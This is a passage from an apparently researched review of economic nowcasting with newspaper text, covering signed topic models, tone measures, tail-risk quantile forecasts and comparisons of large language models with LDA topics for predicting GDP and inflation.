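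The German study asks whether signed topics contain anything that professional forecasters missed. Its benchmark is the median of a Reuters poll of about 20 forecasters. The encompassing test estimates

ε_{t+h} = α + β·f_{t+h} + γ·s_t + u_{t+h}

where f_{t+h} is the poll's forecast, made in quarter t, of growth h quarters later. The forecast's error is ε_{t+h}, and s_t is one signed topic. If γ differs from zero, the topic helps to predict the error. Okuneva and her coauthors ran this regression for ten topics on about 51 quarters between 2006 and 2018. At the 10% level or better, γ was significant for all ten topics one and two quarters ahead, for nine in the current quarter, and for only one ("job cuts") in the previous quarter.

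The test seems to favour the topics, though. The forecasters answered in the first two weeks of a quarter, while the topic series are averages over whole quarters. For the current quarter, the topics would then include about eleven weeks of news that the forecasters could not have read. Only the comparison for the previous quarter is free of this advantage, and there the topics added almost nothing. The study also uses a filter to remove slow trends from the topics. It applies the filter to the full sample in this test, and in real time only in the later forecasts.

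A second concern is that the researchers chose the ten topics using outcomes that the model then had to predict. They calculated each signed topic's correlation with GDP growth in 34 data vintages from 2010 to 2018, the same years their forecasts cover, and favoured topics that often ranked in the top ten. They also used economic judgement, for example to exclude a second topic about financial crises. As a check, they chose topics using only the first vintage, from early 2010, and report qualitatively similar forecasts.

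That check makes it unlikely that hindsight explains the whole result, and so does the size of the correlations. Between 2006 and 2018, the ten topics' correlations with GDP growth ranged from 0.42 to 0.73. Over that many quarters, the best ten of 200 unrelated series would reach about 0.3 by chance, or somewhat more if the series were persistent. The ratings used to train the network, from 2011 to 2020, also overlap with the forecast period, but the researchers removed words that were absent from their pre-2010 articles, such as "Brexit". They estimated the topics only on articles up to 2009.

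### Signed topics added to conventional data

The same study forecast German GDP for 34 quarters, using real-time vintages. One forecast used only the ten signed topics, and another used only conventional economic and financial data. The combined forecast is the simple average of the two. The table gives RMSEs for a dynamic factor model and a MIDAS model with ridge regression, relative to an AR(1). The first column is a backcast, an estimate for the previous quarter made before its official figure is out.

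| Model and data | Previous quarter, day 30 | Current quarter, day 30 | Current quarter, day 60 | Current quarter, day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model, conventional data | 0.65 | 1.13 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Factor model, combined forecast | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| MIDAS, conventional data | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| MIDAS, combined forecast | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Adding news lowers the RMSE of the factor model's nowcasts by 26% at day 30 and by 18% at day 90. For the MIDAS model, the reductions are 15% and 1%. News helps the factor model more because that model makes poor use of the conventional data. At day 60, switching from the factor model to MIDAS without any news would lower the relative RMSE from 0.97 to 0.78, almost as much as adding news to the factor model does. The gain at day 30 is the most convincing because few official figures exist by then and news improves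 both models.

Combining separate forecasts was safer than putting all the series into one model. At day 90, the MIDAS model with both news and conventional data had a relative RMSE of 1.02, compared with 0.73 for conventional data alone. The conventional data don't include opinion surveys, which might have supplied some of the same information as the tone of the news.

In *Text data rule*, Shrub, Rieger and colleagues (2022) used articles from *Handelsblatt*, one of the newspapers in the larger German study, to nowcast the same outcome. They found some benefits from the text but were less positive about it, concluding that information extracted without supervision tends to contain too much noise. Human ratings and a selection of ten topics are two ways to reduce that noise.

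The Dutch study adds signed topics to a factor model with 58 monthly indicators. The topics come from articles published in *Het Financieele Dagblad*, the country's financial newspaper, from January 1985 to January 2021. Van Dijk and de Winter estimate them in layers. A first topic model finds four broad topics (financial markets, firms, economics and politics), a second divides each of these into four, and a third divides each of those 16 into four again, for a total of 64. They re-estimate all the layers every month on the latest 15 years of articles, starting from the previous month's results so that the topics keep their meaning.

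The study reports mean squared errors. The next table shows them as RMSEs of the model with news relative to the same model without news.

| Quarters in the test | Next quarter, month 1 | Current quarter, month 2 | Previous quarter, month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 69, from mid-2003 to the third quarter of 2020 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Without 2020 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Without 2020 and the first quarter of 2009 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

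News makes almost no difference to the nowcasts over all 69 quarters, but it lowers the RMSE by 21% when four of them are excluded. For the nowcasts in the table, those four quarters account for nearly 90% of the conventional model's squared errors, so they determine the full-sample result. Van Dijk and de Winter argue that the pandemic was too unusual to judge a model by. That is reasonable for 2020, but a forecaster would want a model to work in a financial crisis, and the gain falls to 12% when early 2009 is put back in.

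The test is also not fully in real time, because it accounts for publication delays but uses revised figures. The researchers tried several ways of weighting tone scores and chose the one that fitted GDP growth best, which gives the news a small further advantage.

In the earlier version of the study, from 2023, van Dijk and de Winter used the same newspaper and test period but reached nearly the opposite conclusions. They found that 16 signed topics worked better than 64, and that most of the benefit came from crisis quarters. Without the three worst quarters, the 64 topics lowered the RMSE of the month-2 nowcast by only 3%.

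The 2023 version smoothed the topics over six months, while the 2024 version uses monthly averages. The earlier model also had 70 indicators, including opinion surveys, and the later one has no surveys. Although dropping the surveys should make news look more useful, it does not seem to explain the difference in ordinary quarters, where the model without news has an RMSE of about 0.56 in both versions. The smoothing is a more likely cause, because a six-month average responds slowly when the economy turns. Because the result depends so heavily on smoothing, it needs to be confirmed with another newspaper.

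The elaborate topic model added very little. A simpler model without layers, with topics estimated on articles from 1985 to 1999 and then held fixed, gave squared errors within 3% of the full model's. This is evidence for researchers worried about look-ahead bias that fixed topics can still work two decades later.

### Tone without a topic model

A researcher can also measure tone about chosen subjects directly. Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan (2022), in *Forecasting with Economic News*, did this for the economy, unemployment, inflation, manufacturing, the financial sector and monetary policy, using 6.6 million articles from six American newspapers. Their program finds sentences that contain a term for one of these subjects, picks out the words that depend on it grammatically, and gives each word a score between −1 and 1. In a sentence that describes the economy as "more vulnerable", for instance,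 "vulnerable" has a negative score and "more" strengthens it.

This avoids a weakness of the Dutch method, which gives an article one tone and applies it to every topic in the article. A report on record bank profits and falling house prices would get a mixed score for both subjects. Scoring only the words linked to each subject can give banks a positive score and housing a negative one. The daily series adds up the scores of all the sentences, so it reflects the amount of coverage as well as its tone, much like a signed topic. The main drawback is that the method covers only subjects that someone thought to include.

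Adding these series to a model with macroeconomic factors improved forecasts of GDP, employment, industrial production and consumer prices, including at long horizons. The tone of news about the economy was very often the best predictor of GDP and employment, while the tone of news about the financial sector helped predict consumer prices. For the current and previous periods, official data supplied most of the predictive power for nearly all the variables. In the Dutch and German studies, by contrast, news helped most with the current quarter.

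Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan (2024), in *Forecasting GDP in Europe with Textual Data*, applied the method to France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. They collected 27 million articles from 26 newspapers and had a machine translate the foreign-language ones into English. Their question was whether tone still predicts GDP growth when a forecaster already has the European Commission's opinion surveys. They estimate

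Y = α + η·S + β·X + e

where S is one tone series and X contains past GDP growth, three monthly economic indicators, six survey indices and the other tone series. With so many controls and so few quarters, they use a double LASSO:

1. Use a LASSO to select the controls that predict GDP growth.
2. Use another LASSO to select the controls that predict the tone series.
3. Regress GDP growth on the tone series and every control selected in either step.

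The second step matters because a LASSO might drop a survey that is closely related to tone, and the estimated effect of tone would then include the survey's predictive power.

Tone remained a significant predictor at horizons from 30 days to a year before the official release. Because the controls include surveys, the closest substitute for the tone of news, this is better evidence that tone adds information than a comparison with official statistics alone. But the controls include no share prices or interest rates, so tone about the financial sector, which was informative in France and the United Kingdom, might simply reflect the stock market.

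The useful subjects also differed by country. Unemployment and inflation mattered most in Germany, and monetary policy in Spain and Italy. Barbaglia and colleagues suggest that national concerns, such as German worries about inflation, explain the pattern. But six subjects and five countries make 30 combinations, so some differences would appear by chance. The study corrects its p-values for the number of horizons it tests, but this correction does not show that the national differences are real.

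### The same topics with and without a sign

The Dutch study includes the most direct test of tone adjustment. Van Dijk and de Winter replaced their 64 signed topics with the plain shares of the same topics and left the rest of the model unchanged. The table gives approximate RMSEs relative to the model without news, calculated from the study's rounded squared errors, excluding the four extreme quarters.

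| News added to the model | Next quarter, month 1 | Current quarter, month 2 | Previous quarter, month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 plain shares | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 4 signed topics | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 64 signed topics | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Plain topic shares lower the RMSE of the month-2 nowcast by 10%. Signing the shares by whether the coverage is good or bad makes the RMSE 12% lower than with plain shares, but the difference is only 3% a quarter earlier. The advantage of signing is statistically significant at just two of the eight forecast dates, and only at the 10% level, so the evidence is only suggestive.

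Forecasts of the current quarter are more accurate with four broad topics, each signed by whether its coverage is good or bad, than with 64 detailed topics without signs. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the newspaper's overall tone. Forecasters could test whether each topic needs its own sign by adding one series for overall tone to the 64 unsigned topics. If that model forecast as well as one with 64 signed topics, they could skip assigning a tone to each topic.

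Okuneva ran a similar comparison for Germany in the second chapter of the dissertation. Each model adds one text factor to a factor model with conventional data and, this time, surveys. The text factor comes from plain topics, or from topics signed with one of two word lists, weighted by uncertainty words, or signed with the business-cycle classifier. For GDP and investment, the classifier-signed topics gave better forecasts from 2011 to 2018. Plain topics did best from 2008 to 2010, when they were almost an on/off indicator of the crisis, and they also picked up the start of the recovery sooner.

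The German comparison isolates the effect of the sign less well than the Dutch one. The classifier's topics come from a narrower set of articles about the business cycle, while the plain topics come from the whole archive, so part of the difference may come from the articles. Still, in both studies, signing the topics helps forecast GDP in ordinary times.

The signed German topics had weaker correlations with growth in consumption, the outcome for which Ellingsen and colleagues found unsigned attention most useful. Okuneva suggests that a classifier trained on the business cycle misses what matters to households, such as the state of the labour market. If so, forecasters of consumption need articles rated for what they imply about jobs and household incomes.

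## Do news predictors help mainly in crises and for extreme outcomes?

In US monthly data, news improves forecasts of unusually bad and unusually good outcomes much more than forecasts of typical ones. The most thorough study found that news added predictive information to conventional data at various times, including calm ones, so its usefulness isn't limited to crises.

News could help forecasters more in a crisis because it is available sooner than official statistics. In calm times, next quarter's growth will probably resemble this quarter's, which conventional indicators describe well. In a sudden downturn, last month's figures describe conditions that no longer hold, while newspapers report the change the next day. For example, the San Francisco Fed's *Comparing News Sentiment in the Time of COVID-19* shows the tone of US news falling faster from early March 2020 and levelling out by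 early April. Weekly claims for unemployment benefits first showed mass layoffs on 26 March, and the first GDP figure for the quarter came out on 29 April. The news was therefore ahead of the official statistics, but it was not ahead of the stock market, where prices had been falling since late February.

Evidence from GDP nowcasts is inconclusive on whether news helps mainly in crises. In the US, news improved nowcasts mostly during the financial crisis, but the two versions of the Dutch study report different results about when it helps.

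### Scoring a forecast of a bad outcome

A quantile forecast gives the value that an outcome should fall below with a chosen probability, τ. If the 10% quantile of next quarter's growth is −1%, there is a one-in-ten chance that growth will be lower than −1%. Economists call the 5% or 10% quantile of GDP growth "growth-at-risk". The IMF, the New York Fed and the European Central Bank (ECB) publish forecasts of it, according to Schick, an economist at Heidelberg University.

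A linear quantile regression has separate coefficients for every τ:

y_{t+h} = x_t·β_τ + e_{τ,t+h}

Attention to recession can therefore lower the 10% quantile of employment growth a lot and the median hardly at all.

Nobody ever observes the true quantile, so researchers judge the forecast Q against the outcome y with the quantile score:

QS = (y − Q) × (τ − 1 if y ≤ Q, or τ otherwise)

Lower scores are better. When τ is 0.1, the score rises by 0.1 for each point the outcome is above the forecast and by 0.9 for each point it is below. When τ is 0.5, the score is half the absolute error in either direction.

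Suppose growth is 2% in nine quarters and −4% in a tenth. Three forecasters predict the 10% quantile:

| Forecast of the 10% quantile | Score in each calm quarter | Score in the crash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always −1% | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.54 |
| −1% in calm quarters, −3% in the crash | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 0% in calm quarters, −1% in the crash | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.45 |

The second forecaster's score is a third lower than the first's because she predicted the crash. The third missed the crash completely, yet her score is 17% lower than the first's because she recognised that the calm quarters were safe. Better forecasts of the left tail (the low quantiles) therefore don't prove that a model can predict crises.

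### News in the tails of US data

Few researchers have tested news in this way. *Words Matter* (2025), which applies the language of company documents to growth-at-risk, notes that most studies of text predict averages or volatility. The main exception for topic attention is the study by Adämmer and colleagues, whose topics come from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. They tried news partly because professional forecasters tend to be overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow. News may therefore have a better chance of outperforming surveys in the tails than for average growth.

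They forecast employment, industrial production, consumer prices and consumer sentiment with three sets of predictors:

- 98 FRED-MD series, from past vintages
- the same series plus attention to 80 topics
- all of these plus the 80 topics signed by tone

Every model also includes 12 past values of the outcome, so the largest has 270 predictors. At the end of each month, the models forecast that month and the next. Most financial series, like the news data, are available up to the forecast date, so the news data are no more current than share prices and interest rates.

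Three of the five models are linear quantile regressions, which shrink their coefficients with ridge, the LASSO or the horseshoe. The horseshoe shrinks small coefficients almost to zero while leaving large ones nearly unchanged.

The other two models allow non-linear relations. A quantile regression forest sorts past months into groups with similar predictors and keeps every outcome in a group, not just the average. If a group has 20 months, the second-lowest outcome is the 10% quantile. A Gaussian process bases its forecast mainly on past months whose predictors were close to today's.

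The first version by Adämmer and colleagues, from 2023, used only unsigned attention. It fixed the topics in September 1999 and tested forecasts from October 1999 to December 2021. News improved forecasts most in the left tail and in the linear models, and little at the centre of the distribution. The version published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025 added signed topics, which improved the forecasts further, and moved the cutoff to August 1999, which makes 269 test months.

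In the later version, the gains appear in both tails. Ridge was the best linear model overall, which suggests that many topics each contribute a little. With all the predictors, its nowcasts beat a quantile version of the AR(1) in the left tails of employment and production, and in both tails of inflation and consumer sentiment. The improvement from news was especially clear in the left tail of consumer sentiment, which fits the argument that households learn about the economy from newspapers. In the first version, the "state of the economy" topic was among the five most important predictors for nowcasting consumer sentiment in all five models.

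Adämmer and colleagues present the scores as charts, without a table of percentages, and their significance tests don't show whether adding news improves the forecasts. The tests compare the linear models with the AR(1), and the non-linear models with the ridge model that has all the predictors, but never the same model with and without news. The linear models also involve 168 comparisons for each set of predictors (three models, four outcomes, seven quantiles and two horizons), of which about 17 would pass a 10% test by chance if the models were no better than the AR(1).

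The timing of the gains is the most direct evidence on whether news helps mainly in crises. The models improved most on the AR(1) during the Great Recession and the pandemic. But compared with the same models using FRED-MD alone, adding news improved forecasts at different times for different outcomes and methods, not just in short episodes. Conventional data such as credit spreads and jobless claims apparently supplied much of the crisis gain.

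Two further checks count against the idea that news helps mainly because it arrives before official statistics. Topic shares from only the last week of the month added nothing, though the latest articles should be the most useful if speed were the main advantage. The gain from news also seemed even larger six and twelve months ahead, particularly for the risks of low employment, low production and high inflation, although a few weeks' delay in the statistics hardly matters at those horizons.

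Re-estimating the topics with a vocabulary from the whole period, which includes new words such as "Brexit" and "COVID", did not improve the forecasts overall, even though it gave the model information from after the forecast dates.

One of the topics that the models seemed to use most for forecasting employment and production has "food", "disease", "meat" and "animal" as leading words. This looks like an effect of the pandemic, but the measure of importance may be misleading. Adämmer and colleagues measure importance by fitting a LASSO to each model's forecasts over the whole test period and seeing which predictors it keeps. Coverage of disease surged in spring 2020, just as the forecasts became extreme, so the LASSO could pick that topic even if the forecasting model had given it little weight.

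### Does news stand in for a missing curve?

The non-linear models generally forecast the tails better than ridge did, and they gained less from news. Adämmer and colleagues suggest that news may partly make up for non-linear relations that a linear model cannot represent. In *Nonlinearities in macroeconomic tail risk*, Prüser and Huber treat the choice of predictors and the form of the non-linearity as the two keys to forecasting extreme movements in GDP.

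Here is how the substitution could work. Suppose the 10% quantile of growth depends only on the credit spread, s. It starts at 1%, falls by 0.5 points for each of the first two points of spread, and by 2 points for each point after that. No straight line fits this relation. Now suppose newspapers ignore credit markets until the spread reaches 2 and then give them an extra 1% of coverage for each further point. Calling that extra coverage x, the linear equation

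Q = 1 − 0.5·s − 1.5·x

fits perfectly. At a spread of 4, for instance, x is 2 and Q is −4%. News improves the linear model a great deal here, although it contains nothing that the spread doesn't. A forest could learn the bend from the spread alone and would gain nothing from the newspapers.

This can't be the whole explanation, because at six and twelve months the gain from news seemed to grow especially for the non-linear models. The non-linear models' smaller gains at short horizons could also have a more mechanical cause. The forest chooses each split from a random subset of predictors, whose size is about the square root of the total number. That is 10 of 110 predictors without news and 16 of 270 with both sets of topics. The chance that any particular FRED-MD series is available at a split drops from about 9% to 6%, so adding topics makes it harder for the forest to use the best conventional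 predictors. A researcher could separate the two explanations by adding 160 series of pure noise instead of the topics and measuring how much the forest's score worsens.

A forecaster who already uses a non-linear model should expect less from news in the short run. But the most accurate tail forecasts overall came from non-linear models that used both kinds of data.

### Two crises in the euro area

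Ashwin, Kalamara and Saiz (2024), in *Nowcasting Euro area GDP with news sentiment*, compare the financial crisis with the pandemic. They machine-translated articles from 15 European newspapers into English and computed daily measures of tone, not attention. These measures materially improved nowcasts of GDP growth, especially early in the quarter. In the 2021 working paper of the same title (Saiz, Ashwin and Kalamara), the gain came mainly in the first half of the quarter, before opinion surveys and similar indicators were available. Speed seems to matter more here than in the American study, perhaps because GDP is quarterly and other data take longer to arrive.

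The best way to measure tone depended on the shock. General-purpose measures worked better than economics-focused ones when the event was unanticipated. A likely reason is that the first reports of a new kind of crisis are not about economics. An article about overcrowded hospitals contains many negative words, but few from an economic word list. A forecaster who chose a word list because it worked well in ordinary times could have chosen the wrong one for 2020.

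Ashwin and colleagues also found that non-linear models can help capture extreme movements in growth, but only with enough training data, so these models became more useful later in the sample. This is a serious limitation for predicting crises, because a forest builds its forecasts from past outcomes and can never predict a fall deeper than the worst one in its data. When employment collapsed in April 2020, no forest estimated on US data since 1980 could have forecast the size of the drop, even with news data as predictors. A linear model can extrapolate beyond the outcomes in its data, though not reliably.

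### A longer history

*Understanding the Excess Bond Premium* (Benson, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the 180 *Journal* topics to go back further in time and cover more downturns. The excess bond premium is the part of the gap between corporate and government bond yields that measured default risk does not explain. It tends to rise before downturns, possibly because banks and other intermediaries have become less able to take risks, but the series starts only in 1973.

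They use a LASSO to estimate the premium from the topics' shares of the newspaper's front page. The fit depends heavily on how they test it:

| Period and method | Share of the premium's variance explained |
|---|---|
| 1973–1987, the training period | up to 86% |
| From 1988, weights re-estimated with the current month included | 78% |
| From 1988, weights from the month before | 45% |

The last figure is the relevant one for a forecaster. The LASSO typically keeps about 120 topics, and the training period has only 180 months, so a close fit in those years is weak evidence that the model forecasts well.

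A one-point rise in the news-based premium changes forecasts of unemployment, industrial production and recession risk about as much as a one-point rise in the actual premium. The news-based premium rises with coverage of financial intermediaries and crises and falls with political coverage. It also removes much of the predictive power of direct measures of tone. This supports using unsigned attention, though the LASSO has in effect given each topic its own sign.

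Benson and colleagues estimate the LASSO weights on data from 1973 onwards and apply them to front pages from the early 1900s to 1972. The resulting series predicts a range of macroeconomic indicators in those earlier decades. Sixteen US recessions began between 1900 and 1972, compared with three in the test period used by Adämmer and colleagues.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, since both the topics and the weights come from later data. Benson and colleagues say that possible look-ahead bias in the topics needs more work. The attention figures are also noisy. The front page has carried about eight articles a day since 1940, or some 200 a month, so the sampling error is roughly three times that of the full *Journal* archive. This noise should hide a relation rather than create one, which makes the result more impressive. But the Great Depression was so deep that it alone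 could account for much of the relation, and predictive power over a century does not show that news attention adds information beyond conventional data.

Van Binsbergen, Bryzgalova and colleagues, in *Almost 200 years of news based economic sentiment*, come closer to measuring incremental value. From 200 million pages of 13,000 local newspapers, they built a 170-year series of economic sentiment for the United States and for individual states. The series predicts growth in GDP, consumption and employment even after they control for commonly used predictors. States do not always decline together, so state data can provide more separate downturns than national data. Because the series measures tone, it is stronger evidence for newspapers as a source than for topic shares as predictors.

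### Can a forecaster rely on so few episodes?

The worst 5% of the 269 months in the American test amount to about 13 months, and many of them probably fall within two crises that had little in common. The first began with housing and banks and the second with a virus, so a model that learned from the first to give weight to mortgage coverage would not have learned to give weight to hospital coverage. A gain that depends on such episodes may not recur.

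Defenders of news reply that these are the episodes forecasters most need to catch. That is true, and it affects how much evidence a forecaster should demand, but it is not evidence that news will give a warning. In the earlier table, lowering the quantile forecast from −1% to −3% improved the score by 1.8 in the crash quarter. Suppose news might repeat that improvement, but its noise worsens the score by 0.05 in each of the nine calm quarters, or 0.45 in total. News is then worth including if the chance of a repeat is above 25%. If the noise worsens the score by 0.2 a quarter, the total is 1.8, and news is not worth including even if a repeat is certain.

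The reply therefore depends on news doing little harm to forecasts in calm times. Adämmer and colleagues found no material harm in the cases where news did not improve the forecasts. In the US GDP nowcasts, however, adding financial and news series made the earliest ones 5% less accurate.

In *News-Based Sentiment Indicators*, an IMF working paper, Huang, Simpson and colleagues (2019) built indices for 20 countries from *Financial Times* articles published between 1980 and 2019. They counted words such as "fear", "risk" and "crisis", as well as positive and negative language, and found that the indices jump or drift upwards before financial crises. Evidence from 20 countries supports a general claim better than two American episodes do, but many of those countries went through the same crisis in 2008. A forecaster also needs to know how often such an index rises when no crisis follows.

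## Do large language models extract better predictors from news than topic models do?

No comparison so far seems to show that large language models extract better predictors from news than topic models do. Language models classify the tone of an article more accurately than word lists, and the best of those tested in real time nowcast US indicators about as well as the consensus of professional economists. But in the only direct comparison using the same texts and outcome, LDA topics predicted Chinese inflation better than a language model's embeddings did. Tests on past data also suffer from a worse form of look-ahead bias with language models than with topic models, because a language model's training text may contain the figure it has to predict.

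### What word counts miss

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict words from their context. Generative models such as GPT predict the next word and can therefore answer questions. Encoder models such as BERT turn a passage into a list of numbers, which a classifier can use to categorize the passage. Both kinds use word order, which LDA ignores.

Large language models read words in context, which helps them judge whether news is good or bad. As Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models*, "lower inflation" is usually good news and "lower growth" is bad news, although the adjective is the same.

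Language models can also distinguish a forecast from a report, whereas LDA treats "the bank raised rates" and "the bank will raise rates" almost identically. Ayivodji and colleagues sorted sentences from Canadian monetary-policy news into past, present and future, using grammatical analysis, a list of phrases such as "is expected to cut", and a version of BERT trained to recognise statements about the future.

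Generative models can also answer questions about a specific economic variable. A *Wall Street Journal* headline from 1989 reported that the United States had won wider access to Japan's mobile phone market. In a topic model, such an article would raise measured attention to subjects like Japan or telephones. GPT-3.5 inferred from the headline that US share prices would rise and that unemployment and consumer prices would fall.

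### Three ways to get a predictor

That example comes from Bybee (2023), in *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*. Bybee, the lead author of the *Journal* topic study, drew 300 articles at random from each month between 1984 and 2021. For each headline, GPT-3.5 had to answer whether the news would increase or decrease a named variable, or whether the effect was uncertain. The monthly series is a balance statistic:

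balance = (increases − decreases) / (increases + decreases)

If 25 headlines imply higher consumer prices, 18 imply lower ones and 257 are uncertain, the balance is 7/43, or 0.16. These proportions are realistic, since GPT-3.5 answered "uncertain" for 86% of headlines when asked about consumer prices. With only 43 usable answers, the balance has a standard error of about 0.15, nearly as large as the balance itself. The balance also ignores the amount of coverage, so a month with one relevant headline can have the same balance as a month with a hundred. It therefore complements news attention rather than replacing it. *Nowcasting the euro area with social media data* (2025) applies a similar design to Reddit posts about inflation and unemployment.

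Another design uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent each text. The researcher averages the embeddings over each month and regresses the outcome on the averages. Embeddings keep more of the text's content than a single answer does, but a standard BERT model produces 768 unlabeled numbers per passage. With 34 months of data, the best of 768 independent noise series would typically have a correlation of about 0.5 with the outcome.

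*The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026), a study of stock returns, warns that an embedding can predict returns without measuring anything new, because articles keep describing the same lasting features of a firm. It also finds that embeddings contain information that simple event labels lack, but may be worse than the labels at recovering the typical return pattern of each kind of event.

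The most direct design is to prompt the model for the forecast itself, with or without giving it news articles. The model then also weights the evidence, which a regression would otherwise do.

### Agreement with surveys is not accuracy

Bybee compared the balances with the Survey of Professional Forecasters. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison for 2000 to 2021 with Gemma-2-9B, a much smaller model whose weights Google has released. The table shows correlations with the level of the professional forecasts and with their revisions (changes since the previous quarter).

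| Variable | GPT-3.5, level | GPT-3.5, revision | Gemma-2-9B, level | Gemma-2-9B, revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Consumption growth | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Industrial production | 0.33 | 0.35 | −0.16 | 0.36 |
| Consumer prices | −0.12 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | −0.37 | 0.34 | −0.40 | −0.20 |

The smaller model does about as well, except on the Treasury bill rate. In the 2008 crisis, professional forecasters predicted a fall in the rate, but the model predicted a rise because it did not account for the Federal Reserve's rate cuts. Chen and colleagues corrected the error by strengthening a part of the network associated with central-bank bond purchases. However, they already knew which forecast was wrong, which a forecaster in 2008 would not have known.

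These correlations measure how well a model's output matches forecasters' views, which can be far from accurate. In Bybee's stock market results, the balances for share prices have an average correlation of 0.47 with surveys of investors and chief financial officers, but both are negatively correlated with later returns. Chen and colleagues state that they do not aim to establish forecasting performance.

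One of Bybee's tests comes closer to measuring accuracy, by checking whether the balance predicts the professionals' errors, as it should if the professionals respond too slowly to news. Across the series, the correlation is 0.14, so the balance explains about 2% of the variance in the errors. The correlation is 0.31 for industrial production, but 0.06 for GDP growth and 0.01 for consumption, and neither of the last two is distinguishable from zero. Even the correlation for industrial production is hard to interpret, because nearly all the outcomes occurred before GPT-3.5's training ended.

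### Better measures of tone

Mavillonio and colleagues tested whether language models measure tone more accurately than word lists. They applied FinBERT, a version of BERT adapted to financial text, to 143,755 English-language articles published in 2025. Because FinBERT can process only about 512 word fragments at a time, they classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative and combined the results. They had 444 paid participants rate 588 of the articles as a benchmark. FinBERT's scores agreed with these ratings more closely than two word-list measures did, and were much better at separating positive, neutral and negative articles.

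The advantage has not always been so clear. *Stable Sentiment and Persistent Dynamics in U.S. Economic News over 45 Years* (2026) reports that the creators of the San Francisco Fed's sentiment index also tried BERT, which performed about as well as their word-based method in a smaller test. They left it out because it was less transparent and the sample was limited. Neither comparison tests macroeconomic forecasts, and the FinBERT series covers only four quarters, too few to test a forecast of GDP.

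Ayivodji and colleagues estimated 20 LDA topics on their Canadian articles and used them to forecast GDP growth and consumer price inflation from 2003 to the third quarter of 2023. Topic shares adjusted for both tense and tone gave larger gains than plain shares, while adjusting for tense alone added little. The relative RMSEs below are for the combined forecast from all their models, using the topics adjusted for tense and tone. The benchmark is a random walk, which for growth means repeating the latest figure.

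| Outcome | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 6 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

The improvements look large against a very weak benchmark, the random walk. If quarterly growth were uncorrelated over time, always predicting its average would give an RMSE 0.71 times that of the random walk, and the GDP results are close to that figure. For inflation, the gains are largest at two and six quarters ahead and smallest at four and eight. Seasonal price changes would produce this pattern, because the random walk repeats a figure from the opposite season at two and six quarters and from the same season at four and eight. The models contain only text and past values of the outcome, so the test does not measure what text adds to conventional data.

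The study also provides only weak evidence that a language model is necessary, because adjusting the topics for uncertainty instead of tone produced similar gains, and the uncertainty measure is a count of words such as "risk" and "unclear".

### Topics and embeddings on the same posts

*LLM-Powered CPI Prediction Inference with Online Text Time Series* (Fan, Lv and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison, but it uses social media posts instead of newspaper articles. Fan and colleagues collected about 120 million posts from 2019 to 2023 on Weibo, a Chinese social network. They used ChatGPT to label 20,000 of them, then trained BERT models on those labels to narrow the collection to 5.8 million posts about inflation. They derived LDA topics and BERT embeddings from these posts and selected two series of each kind.

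They also had a BERT model score how strongly each post implied rising prices, and built a daily inflation index from the scores. The next table compares forecasts of monthly consumer price inflation over eight overlapping test windows, which last 8 to 15 months and all end in December 2023. The figures are RMSEs relative to an autoregression.

| Text predictors | Average of all eight windows | 11-month window | Average of the other seven |
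|---|---|---|---|
| LDA topics | 0.865 | 0.819 | 0.872 |
| BERT embeddings | 1.466 | 1.339 | 1.484 |
| LDA topics and language-model index | 0.848 | 0.589 | 0.885 |
| BERT embeddings and language-model index | 0.964 | 1.033 | 0.954 |

In every window, forecasts using the topics were more accurate than the autoregression, while those using the embeddings were less accurate. Fan and colleagues suggest that the embeddings are noisier. Adding the language-model index to the topics lowered the average error by 2%, but this gain came entirely from the 11-month window. In five of the eight windows, forecasts using the topics were more accurate without the index.

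The comparison is small, since all eight windows share the same final months of a single year. BERT is also an old model, and embeddings from a newer one might do better. The result still shows that a more sophisticated representation of text can produce a worse predictor when there are only a few dozen months of data.

*Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?* (2026) compares several representations of the news with a count of documents as predictors of Australian electricity prices. The best representation, based on embeddings, had a 16% lower average error than word frequencies, but a 1% higher error than the count. Its error also did not differ significantly from that of a placebo with the same embeddings shifted in time. Electricity prices are not a macroeconomic outcome, but a count of relevant articles would be an easy-to-compute benchmark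 for forecasts of GDP or inflation too.

### Nowcasts in real time

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, tested models in real time instead of on past data. They gave web search to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, and asked them every hour for nowcasts of 16 US indicators, stopping before each official release. The releases ran from December 2025 to early May 2026. The main benchmark was Bloomberg's survey of professional economists.

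They combined the indicators by their importance for the stock market. The difference between a model's nowcast and the consensus implies a surprise, and past data show how much share prices usually move after a surprise of that size. The score compares the implied movement with the actual one around the release:

score = (SS_consensus − SS_model) / (SS_consensus + SS_model)

SS is the sum of squared errors in predicting the market's movement. The consensus implies no surprise, so it always predicts no movement and scores zero.

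GPT-5 scored +0.004, a statistical tie with the consensus. The other three scored somewhat below zero, and the smaller Qwen3 model did no better than an automatically chosen time-series model. Share prices also move for other reasons, which limits how high a model can score. If surprises explained 10% of the variation in the market's movements, a model that knew every official figure in advance would score only about 0.05.

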